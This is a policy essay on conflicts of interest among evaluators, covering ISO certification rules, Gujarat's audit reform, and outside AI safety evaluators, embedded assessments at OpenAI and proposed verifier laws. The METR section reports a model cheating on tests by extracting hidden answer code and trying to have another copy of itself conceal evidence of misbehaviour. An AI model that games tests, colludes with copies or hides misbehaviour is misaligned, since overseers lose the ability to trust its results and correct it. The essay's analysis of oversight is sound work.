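If people cannot reliably put a role aside, someone else could do the judging. Two international standards set out how to arrange this. ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify people, such as welders or financial planners. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify companies' management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to control things like quality or information security.

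ISO/IEC 17024 is closer to the dual role because it deals with teaching people and then judging their competence. Its 2012 edition let one organisation both train and certify people, provided it kept certification independent of training. The organisation could not suggest that buying its course would make the certificate easier or cheaper to get, or require its own course if an equivalent one existed elsewhere.

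Under the final draft of the new edition, organisations would have to show that they control the conflict, instead of individual trainers having to wait two years. In *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, a presentation for a company that accredits certifiers, Anastasopoulos (2026) calls this approach "evidence-based, not rule-based". It could be a better safeguard than an arbitrary interval, but it is harder to enforce because inspectors have to judge whether an organisation has controlled a trainer's bias instead of just checking a date.

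The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 restricts advising and certifying the same company. It defines consultancy as taking part in setting up, running or maintaining the client's management system, which would include writing the client's procedures or recommending specific solutions to its problems. A certification body and all other parts of the same legal entity may not offer such consultancy at all. If a related organisation advised the client, the standard accepts a wait of at least two years before certification. The same minimum applies before an individual consultant can take part in the client's audit.

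Training doesn't count as consultancy under ISO/IEC 17021-1 if the trainer gives only general information. A certifier may run a course explaining what the quality standard requires, but its trainer may not tell a client how to reorganise its purchasing department to comply. A similar rule for a governance institute would allow a public course on directors' duties but forbid advice on which committees a particular board should set up. The New Zealand institute's in-house programmes, which start from a board's own goals, would fall between the two.

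This distinction makes sense for the self-review threat, because a certifier that gives only general lessons has designed nothing that it will later inspect. It works less well against shared error, because the general courses it permits can spread a mistake to everyone who takes them, not just to one client.

Adoption of a rule, even by many countries and professions, is not evidence that it works. Studies of partial separation are not very encouraging. The Indian rating agencies still gave higher ratings to customers of their separate subsidiaries, and there is little evidence that operational separation improved British audits. Neither case tests a two-year wait between teaching and examining.

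The new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 may provide a test. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026) gives certifiers accredited by IAS until March 27, 2029, to adopt the new edition. If certifiers adopt it at different times and some then drop the two-year wait, researchers could check whether more of those certifiers' own trainees start to pass. Better training could also raise the pass rate, so researchers would need to track how successful candidates perform at work too. If welders certified by their own trainers later made more faulty welds than other certified welders, the trainers had probably been too lenient.

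### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a reform can make evaluators more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. A factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure its pollution and recommend ways to reduce it. The factory is the overseen party, and the regulator is the overseer that relies on the audit.

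Gujarat already had several rules to keep auditors honest. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, each audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

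Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
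- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also ordered surprise repeat readings at some of those factories near the end of the second year. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for soot and other particles in the air, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range, so factories were not controlling their pollution just well enough to comply.

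Across all pollutants, about 56 in every 100 repeat readings at these factories met the standard, and auditors falsely reported another 29 as meeting it. The new rules cut the false reports by about 80%, to between 5 and 6 in every 100. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at factories under the new rules. This suggests that the reform changed the auditors' behaviour rather than just attracting more honest firms.

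Factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall difference depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

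The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The regulator seldom closed factories or cut off their power for small violations, but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and better evaluation changed conduct where the overseer was likely to act on it.

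### Why the parts of the package are hard to separate

The Gujarat experiment does not show that changing the payer is enough, because every factory under the new rules got the same package of changes and there were too few factories to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If a central fund had paid but factories had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have won more work. If the researchers had assigned auditors but not checked their work, an auditor could have taken the fee and invented the readings, or accepted a bribe.

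There are some clues about what the individual parts contributed. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. The timing suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at those factories at the same time. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at factories under the old rules after a surprise check on one of their clients. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, since an audit firm that earned more under the new rules also had more money for its other audits, yet continued to report less pollution in them.

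The case for payer reform therefore depends on changing how evaluators are paid and chosen, and on checking their work. Investors already pay for many ESG ratings, but those ratings rose for the new owners' clients anyway. A reform for board reviewers or AI verifiers that copied only the central fund might not reproduce Gujarat's results.

Moore and colleagues found that paying for accuracy did not remove bias, but it seems to have helped in Gujarat. This may be because many of Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers and could stop. The agents in the laboratory apparently believed their biased valuations, so they saw little to correct even when offered a bonus. Rewards for accuracy should therefore work better against deliberate leniency than against sincere mistakes.

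Gujarat also had a quantity that someone else could measure, which board evaluation lacks. A regulator could still assign board reviewers at random, pay them from a levy and order a second review of one board in five. At the New Zealand institute's highest price of NZ$10,995 per evaluation, the second reviews would add an average of NZ$2,199 per board. But if two reviewers disagreed about a board's competence, nobody could resolve the disagreement by measurement.

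Paying reviewers according to how well they agreed could make shared errors worse. A reviewer who spotted an unusual weakness would lose money if the second reviewer missed it, so reviewers would be safest reporting whatever most others would say. Gujarat's repeat readings had a milder version of this limitation. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so they could catch an auditor who invented a number but not a fault in the method.

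### Which remedy meets which threat

Only an examiner who learned the subject elsewhere directly addresses the mistakes that a teacher and pupil share. The main argument for such an examiner still rests on arithmetic, because none of these experiments compared examiners with different educations. Research on second opinions offers some support, but it concerned biased advice rather than shared mistakes.

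An independently educated examiner could still want to please a board that chooses and pays for the evaluation, or become friendly with its directors over several reviews. A stronger arrangement would also have someone other than the board select the examiner, limit repeat appointments and include occasional checks by another examiner. The table rates each remedy on its own.

| Remedy | Self-interest threat | Self-review threat | Familiarity threat | Shared error |
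|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Weak, and may backfire | Weak | Weak | No |
| Promise of impartiality | Weak | Weak | Weak | No |
| Two-year wait for individual trainers | No, because their firm can still profit | Partly | Partly | No |
| Separate firms for teaching and judging | Partly, because the judge still wants to be rehired | Yes | Partly, because repeat reviews build new ties | No |
| Selection and flat payment by a third party | Mostly, if the evaluator can sell the client nothing else | No, unless former teachers are ineligible | Partly, if assignments rotate | No |
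| Random re-checks and pay for accuracy | Yes, where someone can measure the truth | Partly | Partly | No, if the checker uses the same method |
| Examiner who learned the subject elsewhere | No | Yes, if the examiner's firm did not teach or advise the overseer | No | Yes, as far as the examiner's errors are independent |

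## AI safety evaluators as advisers and judges

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and several also invite outsiders to test them. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the evaluators tested how well the model could work alone on long tasks, whether it deceived people or undermined oversight, and how good it was at hacking.

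AI safety evaluators are in much the same position as auditors and rating agencies. Boards, regulators and legislators use the evaluators' results to oversee AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select.

AI safety evaluators depend largely, but not entirely, on developers' cooperation. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, sometimes evaluates models after release without the developer's involvement. But the developer took part in seven of the nine assessments METR lists from March 2023 to April 2025. The other two were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. If a developer keeps a model private, an evaluator needs permission to test it.

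### The market in late 2026

Most of the specialist evaluators are small. Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave and investigates incidents. Goodfire makes tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. AVERI designs audits of AI developers, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates developers on how they manage risk.

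| Organisation | What it sells or publishes | Money and other support | Whom it advises | Whom or what it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Reports on models' abilities and developers' risks | No pay for risk assessments; developers supply access and tokens | Developers, through private reports | Developers and their models |
| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming; Watcher, a monitoring product | OpenAI supplies computing for its pilot there | OpenAI, on its alignment methods; US senators | OpenAI's models and how it trains them |
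| Transluce | Evaluations, investigations, software for studying AI agents | Non-profit; OpenAI covers computing for its pilot but pays no fee | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; other evaluators | Models and developers' internal tests |
| Goodfire | Interpretability software and research | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's training runs |
| AVERI | Proposals for auditing developers | Refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives; accepts model credits from six companies | Developers, auditors and policymakers | The quality of existing outside assessments |
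| SaferAI | Ratings of developers' risk management | Non-profit | European standard-setters | Developers |
| Government institutes | Model tests, guidance for evaluators | Taxpayers | Governments and outside evaluators | Models |
| Large consultancies | Governance advice, training, assurance | Client fees | Managers and boards | Companies' accounts and controls |

None of those listed in the last column is a board, a regulator or a legislature, so the usual conflict in this market is the one auditors face when they advise a company they also grade. It takes an unusual form here because several evaluators accept no fee but depend on developers for access to models, computing and sometimes their next job.

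### OpenAI's right to approve METR's report

In June 2026 METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it left out the tasks where the model cheated.

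METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI progress and partly because of other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Because its own test had failed, METR had to rely on evidence from the company it was judging. An auditor in that position would normally check the company's figures.

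OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents, since this suggested that the company would also catch worse ones. The inference is reasonable, but an evaluator that depends on voluntary disclosure has a reason to treat companies that disclose favourably. METR added that if later models seemed to misbehave less, they might only have learned to hide it, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

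METR said that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change the conclusions or tone. But METR also warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

That candour makes the report more believable, but readers still have to take METR's word for what happened in the review. A right of approval can also affect a report without anyone using it, because writers who know that a company's lawyers will read a draft may leave out a sentence they expect the lawyers to dispute. METR could not have ruled this out even by publishing every draft.

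For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A private report of this kind is useful advice to the developer, so METR was advising the companies as well as judging them.

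### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment that found Anthropic had significantly sped up its model development with AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the finding made people in the field worry that the leading companies were close to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some called for new regulation.

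Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, pointed out that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR had also answered "No" to a checklist question about whether any evaluator was simultaneously working for the company. The answer was accurate, since discussing a job is different from holding one, but the checklist did not cover the most obvious personal conflict in the project.

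METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a better test. Under it, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders probably would, at least if the person helped reach the conclusions. They might care much less if the person only prepared data that colleagues then checked.

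It isn't clear which way a wish to please Anthropic would have pushed the result. Bak-Coleman notes that the assessment came before Anthropic's planned initial public offering. Evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research could both alarm regulators and attract investors. Much like a shareholder whose board was graded by its own trainer, a reader who knew about the job talks would have reason to trust the finding less but could not tell whether it was too high or too low.

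There is no evidence that the talks affected the assessment, and the result was uncomfortable for Anthropic. But METR could easily have avoided the question by moving the evaluator to other work until the talks ended. American audit firms already face a one-year cooling-off period after some similar job moves from auditor to client.

### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its staff, models or internal systems. After Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12, 2026, to give them "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

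| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers work at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |
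| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but it agreed with OpenAI to look only at that run.

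Apollo Research centres its assessment on four claims that it will try to confirm or refute: training did not encourage models to undermine their developer, strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, models have not tried it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Such claims give an evaluator something definite to disprove, and Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends the method to other evaluators. But a serious problem outside the agreed claims might go unexamined.

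The terms of publication are looser than those METR accepted in June. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

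Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in more detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

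The committee's role is an improvement on the June arrangement because an overseer will see what the public can't. This matters most for the internal models, because outsiders know least about them and the ban on publishing covers them. If Transluce finds something alarming in one of them, the committee may be the only body outside OpenAI's management able to act. But the committee is still part of the OpenAI organisation, and outsiders will not be able to tell whether it acted.

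Critics mostly object to the limits on evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees who are not on an approved list can contact Apollo's team, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter a worried employee from getting in touch. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

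Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo complained in public three weeks into the pilot, which an evaluator afraid of offending OpenAI would be unlikely to do, so the right to describe the limits on its access seems to have some value.

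### What the pilot does about conflicts of interest

OpenAI's announcement lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the pilot's protocols. OpenAI also reviews the staff Transluce proposes to send, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It is odd for the company under assessment to screen its assessors for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to exclude someone who might pass secrets to a rival or who holds a rival's shares, but much less reason to exclude someone who hopes to work at OpenAI.

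The strongest incentive in Transluce's terms may be the prospect of a second assessment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with an assessment that has broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. A harsh report on the pilot could make OpenAI less generous when they do. But outsiders know about the plan, so OpenAI would attract suspicion if it dropped Transluce straight after an unfavourable report. Such publicity protects a well-known evaluator better than an obscure one.

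Apollo Research faces a different difficulty, a possible self-review threat. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's pilot builds on earlier joint work with OpenAI, in which Apollo stress-tested training methods meant to prevent scheming. If OpenAI changed those methods in response, Apollo may now be judging training that it helped to improve. But stress-testing someone else's method is much less of a commitment than designing it, and the earlier work must also have taught Apollo where to look for problems. Such knowledge spillover is more plausible here than for most board trainers.

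Goodfire's part of the pilot looks more like consulting than judging. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI" and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. These ties matter little if Goodfire is helping to debug models, but they would matter a great deal if overseers treated its findings as an independent judgment.

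The four evaluators study different, though overlapping, subjects, so they don't provide four opinions on one question. Transluce studies OpenAI's tests, METR studies a training run, and Apollo studies attempts to subvert control. Nobody has asked two of them to do the same work separately and compare the results, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

Different evaluators might make similar mistakes. Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member and former chief operating officer had also been a founding adviser to Transluce, and that many evaluators' staff come from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. In the example of the 100 questions, an examiner with similar training found only 5 of the overseer's 20 errors. Nobody has measured how many errors METR and Transluce share, but people who read the same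 papers and change jobs within one small field probably make quite a few of the same ones.

OpenAI has also tried to influence what evaluators look for. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly allow this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is repaired. But if the published report describes only the repaired system, overseers may not learn how long the problem went unnoticed.

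### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define what makes an evaluation independent. In December 2025 it issued AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so it will be applying a standard it helped write.

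AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. The checklist question that METR answered about its staff also covers work for a direct competitor.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatures. It says embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, and take no payment or reward that depends on their findings. It also asks developers to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. This would help guard against shared errors if the evaluators were different enough.

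Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has many loopholes. Besides its handling of job talks and recent employment, he objects to how it treats competitors. AEF-1 forbids OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that is assessing OpenAI, but the same rule doesn't stop Anthropic from doing so. A rival that controlled the evaluator could gain from a harsh verdict, just as OpenAI could gain from a lenient one. Bak-Coleman's example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, though he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control.

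Bak-Coleman also gives a hypothetical example. The founder of an AI company passes his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation firm with money from an investor's charity, and evaluates his old company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he fears that a poor report would end his access. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

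The example is a fair criticism of the checklist but less so of the standard as a whole, because AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. An honest evaluator would have to mention the sister and the job. METR did disclose its evaluator's job talks. But a general duty is easier to overlook than a specific question, because it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts. Moore and colleagues found that people greatly underestimated how far their role had biased them.

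Some cases in his post suggest that evaluators do overlook possible conflicts of interest. A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on how persuasive AI can be, contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. There is no sign that either did biased work, and readers might have decided that neither connection mattered, but they should have been told about both.

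Evaluators' interest in future access to private models is harder to deal with than any of the ties that Bak-Coleman wants them to disclose. Every evaluator that needs such access has the same reason to stay on good terms with developers, so every report would carry the same disclosure, and readers could not use it to decide which report to trust.

### Two replies

The usual defence of using former employees and consultants is that experts are scarce, and that people who have trained large models know where to look for problems. How many experts a stricter rule would exclude depends on its wording. Suppose 40 people could lead an assessment of a frontier developer, and 8 of them recently worked at each of three developers, 24 in all. If the rule excludes people only from judging their own former employer, 32 remain for each assessment. If it treats ties to competitors as equally serious,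 as the American heart associations do for guideline panels, only 16 remain. Losing that many is a good argument against a long ban covering the whole industry, but evaluators could still be asked whether they are discussing a job with the company, since the question excludes nobody.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so it loses no fee if a developer dislikes its report. This is a substantial safeguard that rating agencies and auditors lack. Refusing payment does not resolve the objections about job offers or access, and it means a non-profit must get its money from someone else. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

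A donor who owns shares in AI companies has less control over an evaluator's verdict than a client does. The donor may not know that an assessment is under way, and may care more about AI risk than about the shares. But evaluators can still guess what their donors would like to read. Disclosing large donors' holdings would let outsiders judge whether the connection matters, and would cause evaluators little trouble beyond some awkward conversations.

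### Who teaches the overseers

None of the assessments by METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire grades the competence of a board, regulator or legislature that the evaluator has trained. An AI consultancy could be doing this without public knowledge, though, because boards usually keep their evaluations private. Large consultancies are the most likely to do so, since they already sell training and governance advice to boards and would only need to add a board review.

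Among the specialist evaluators, Transluce comes closest to the dual role in its relationship with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In its full report, Transluce will teach this oversight committee what a good alignment test looks like and where OpenAI's tests fall short. Transluce will not grade the committee, but the forum's open letter calls for embedded evaluators to examine developers' "oversight" practices as well as their models. "Oversight" may refer only to how companies monitor their AI systems, but if it came to include the board, an evaluator could end up reporting on whether the committee had responded well to the evaluator's own advice.

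An embedded evaluator who both advises a committee and judges its competence would be tempted to equate competence with agreement. To that evaluator, a committee would look diligent if it adopted every recommendation and obstructive if it rejected one, even for good reasons. Someone else should therefore judge the committee, preferably after reading both the evaluator's report and the committee's reasons for its decisions.

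AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to an international network of government institutes that completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The institutes are thus teaching the people who judge AI developers. If governments later asked the institutes to decide which evaluators were competent, an institute would be judging people it had helped teach, using its network's guidance. Common guidance makes results easier to compare, but the institute and the evaluators it judged would share any error in it.

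Briefing legislators is further from the dual role of teaching overseers and judging their competence. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken in the US Senate about misaligned AI. Senators are overseers, and Apollo could influence which risks they think matter and which tests they find convincing. But senators hear from many people with opposing interests, and nobody has asked Apollo to judge their competence. The narrower concern is that Apollo sells or supplies the kind of evaluation it recommends, so legislators who follow its advice may increase demand for its work.

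Transluce's part in writing AEF-1 is a conflict of interest, even though the standard judges evaluators rather than overseers. Organisations that write the test for their own independence have a reason to set requirements they can easily meet. Outsiders who do not want to do evaluations, such as medical editors who have spent years on conflict policies, could review the next edition at little cost.

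### How many clients an evaluator needs

An evaluator that charges developers has very few potential clients, so it is hard to stay within the usual professional limits on income from one client, which are 10% or 15% of annual fees. If every client paid the same amount, the evaluator would need at least seven clients to meet a 15% limit, because six would each provide almost 17% of its fees. It would need at least ten to meet a 10% limit.

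Suppose five frontier developers each pay an evaluator $1 million a year. The table shows how much it would have to earn elsewhere.

| Limit per client | Equal clients needed | Total income needed | Income needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $10 million | $5 million |
| 15% | 7 | $6.67 million | $1.67 million |
| 20% | 5 | $5 million | None |

The other income must also come from several sources, because a single customer that supplied the missing $1.67 million would account for 25% of the total and also exceed the limit.

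The limit is harder to meet when clients pay different amounts. If one developer paid $2 million and the other four paid $750,000 each, the developers would still pay $5 million in total, but the evaluator would need $13.3 million in income to keep the largest client at 15%. It would have to find the other $8.3 million elsewhere, five times as much as before. Under a higher limit of the kind AVERI's proposal suggests, say 20%, five equal clients would be enough, but losing one would cost the evaluator a fifth of its income.

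A limit on fees also misses support in kind. A non-profit might receive $10 million in donations and take no cash from developers, but accept $2 million worth of free model use from one of them. That developer would provide 17% of the non-profit's resources, which would exceed a 15% limit if the limit covered support in kind. The figure probably understates the dependence, because access to an unreleased model is harder to replace than a donor when no one else can sell it.

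Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for outside assessments unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the industry's Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. An evaluator paid only by that fund would get all its income from one source, and if five developers contributed equally, each would indirectly supply 20%. This would formally break both limits, but it could protect the evaluator better than seven separate contracts, because no single developer could cut off its income after a bad report. That protection depends on who runs the fund. If the developers ran it, they could agree to drop an evaluator that troubled them all.

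Evaluators know a great deal that boards and regulators need to learn, so training overseers is an obvious source of extra income. At $20,000 a course, an evaluator would have to sell 84 courses a year to raise the missing $1.67 million. If it sold them to the boards of the same five developers, the money would still come from the clients it was trying to depend on less. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, a large training contract with a developer would also count as significant commercial business.

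The letter says nothing similar about selling courses to regulators or legislative committees. Income from the courses would make an evaluator less dependent on developers, and regulators and legislators badly need the knowledge. But the evaluator would have a financial interest in how much training these overseers think they need, and would be a poor judge of how well they do their jobs. Regulators whom METR had taught to assess AI risk, for example, would also be less likely to notice a mistake in a METR report.

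The safest customers are the boards of banks, hospitals and other organisations that use AI but don't develop it. An evaluator could teach those boards to question their managers about AI without grading either group, but it would have to keep refusing to grade them. If investors began to judge boards on their oversight of AI, many of these boards would want an outside opinion to show shareholders, and they would turn first to the firm that had taught them.

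## Who would choose and pay AI verifiers under new laws

METR, Apollo and Transluce negotiated their access to OpenAI privately, and OpenAI could have refused it. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws that give some private verifiers official status, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire one. Both laws and the bill let the developer choose its verifier.

### The FRONTIER Act

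Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Only those that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's risk controls are good enough. The test is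 whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Honest experts could easily disagree about that, so an IVO that wanted to please its client would have plenty of room to.

The developer would choose the IVO and presumably pay it. For the yearly audit, the bill bars the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. It has no equally explicit rule for IVOs, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write conflict-of-interest rules for them, which would have to cover their funding and staff. To get a licence, an IVO would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry, even though all the companies it verified would belong to that industry. Whether it could show this would depend largely on whether the regulations treated developers' fees as a tie to the industry.

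In other ways the bill improves on the terms that METR and Transluce accepted. A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, including work on models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the report would describe any material limits on the IVO's access. The developer could redact the public version but could not keep the original from the government.

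The IVO would also advise the developer it judges. Its report would recommend corrective actions, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The IVO would find it awkward to fail a developer that had followed its recommendations. This self-review threat is hard to avoid entirely, since a verifier that finds a fault usually has some idea how to fix it. But American rules forbid a credit rating agency to rate an issuer after making recommendations about the issuer's activities.

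An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, but not if it had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives it a reason to be strict, and possibly to recommend too much, because an extra recommendation does it little harm and might save its licence.

However, the bill would remove another deterrent to leniency. Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Auditors' greater fear of lawsuits may be one reason researchers have found clearer bias among rating agencies than among auditors. The case for immunity is that a single claim could bankrupt a small evaluator, so few might apply for a licence without that protection.

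GAO would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the AI industry. The reports wouldn't assess whether the Under Secretary's staff could tell a good IVO from a bad one. The Under Secretary would set up procedures for forming expert panels to advise on licences. The provisions on licensing and verification don't address whether an IVO could train the Under Secretary's staff.

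### California's two laws

A weaker version of California's SB 813 became law, though AI Frontiers counts the bill as failed. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the governor approved it on September 9, 2026, after votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate.

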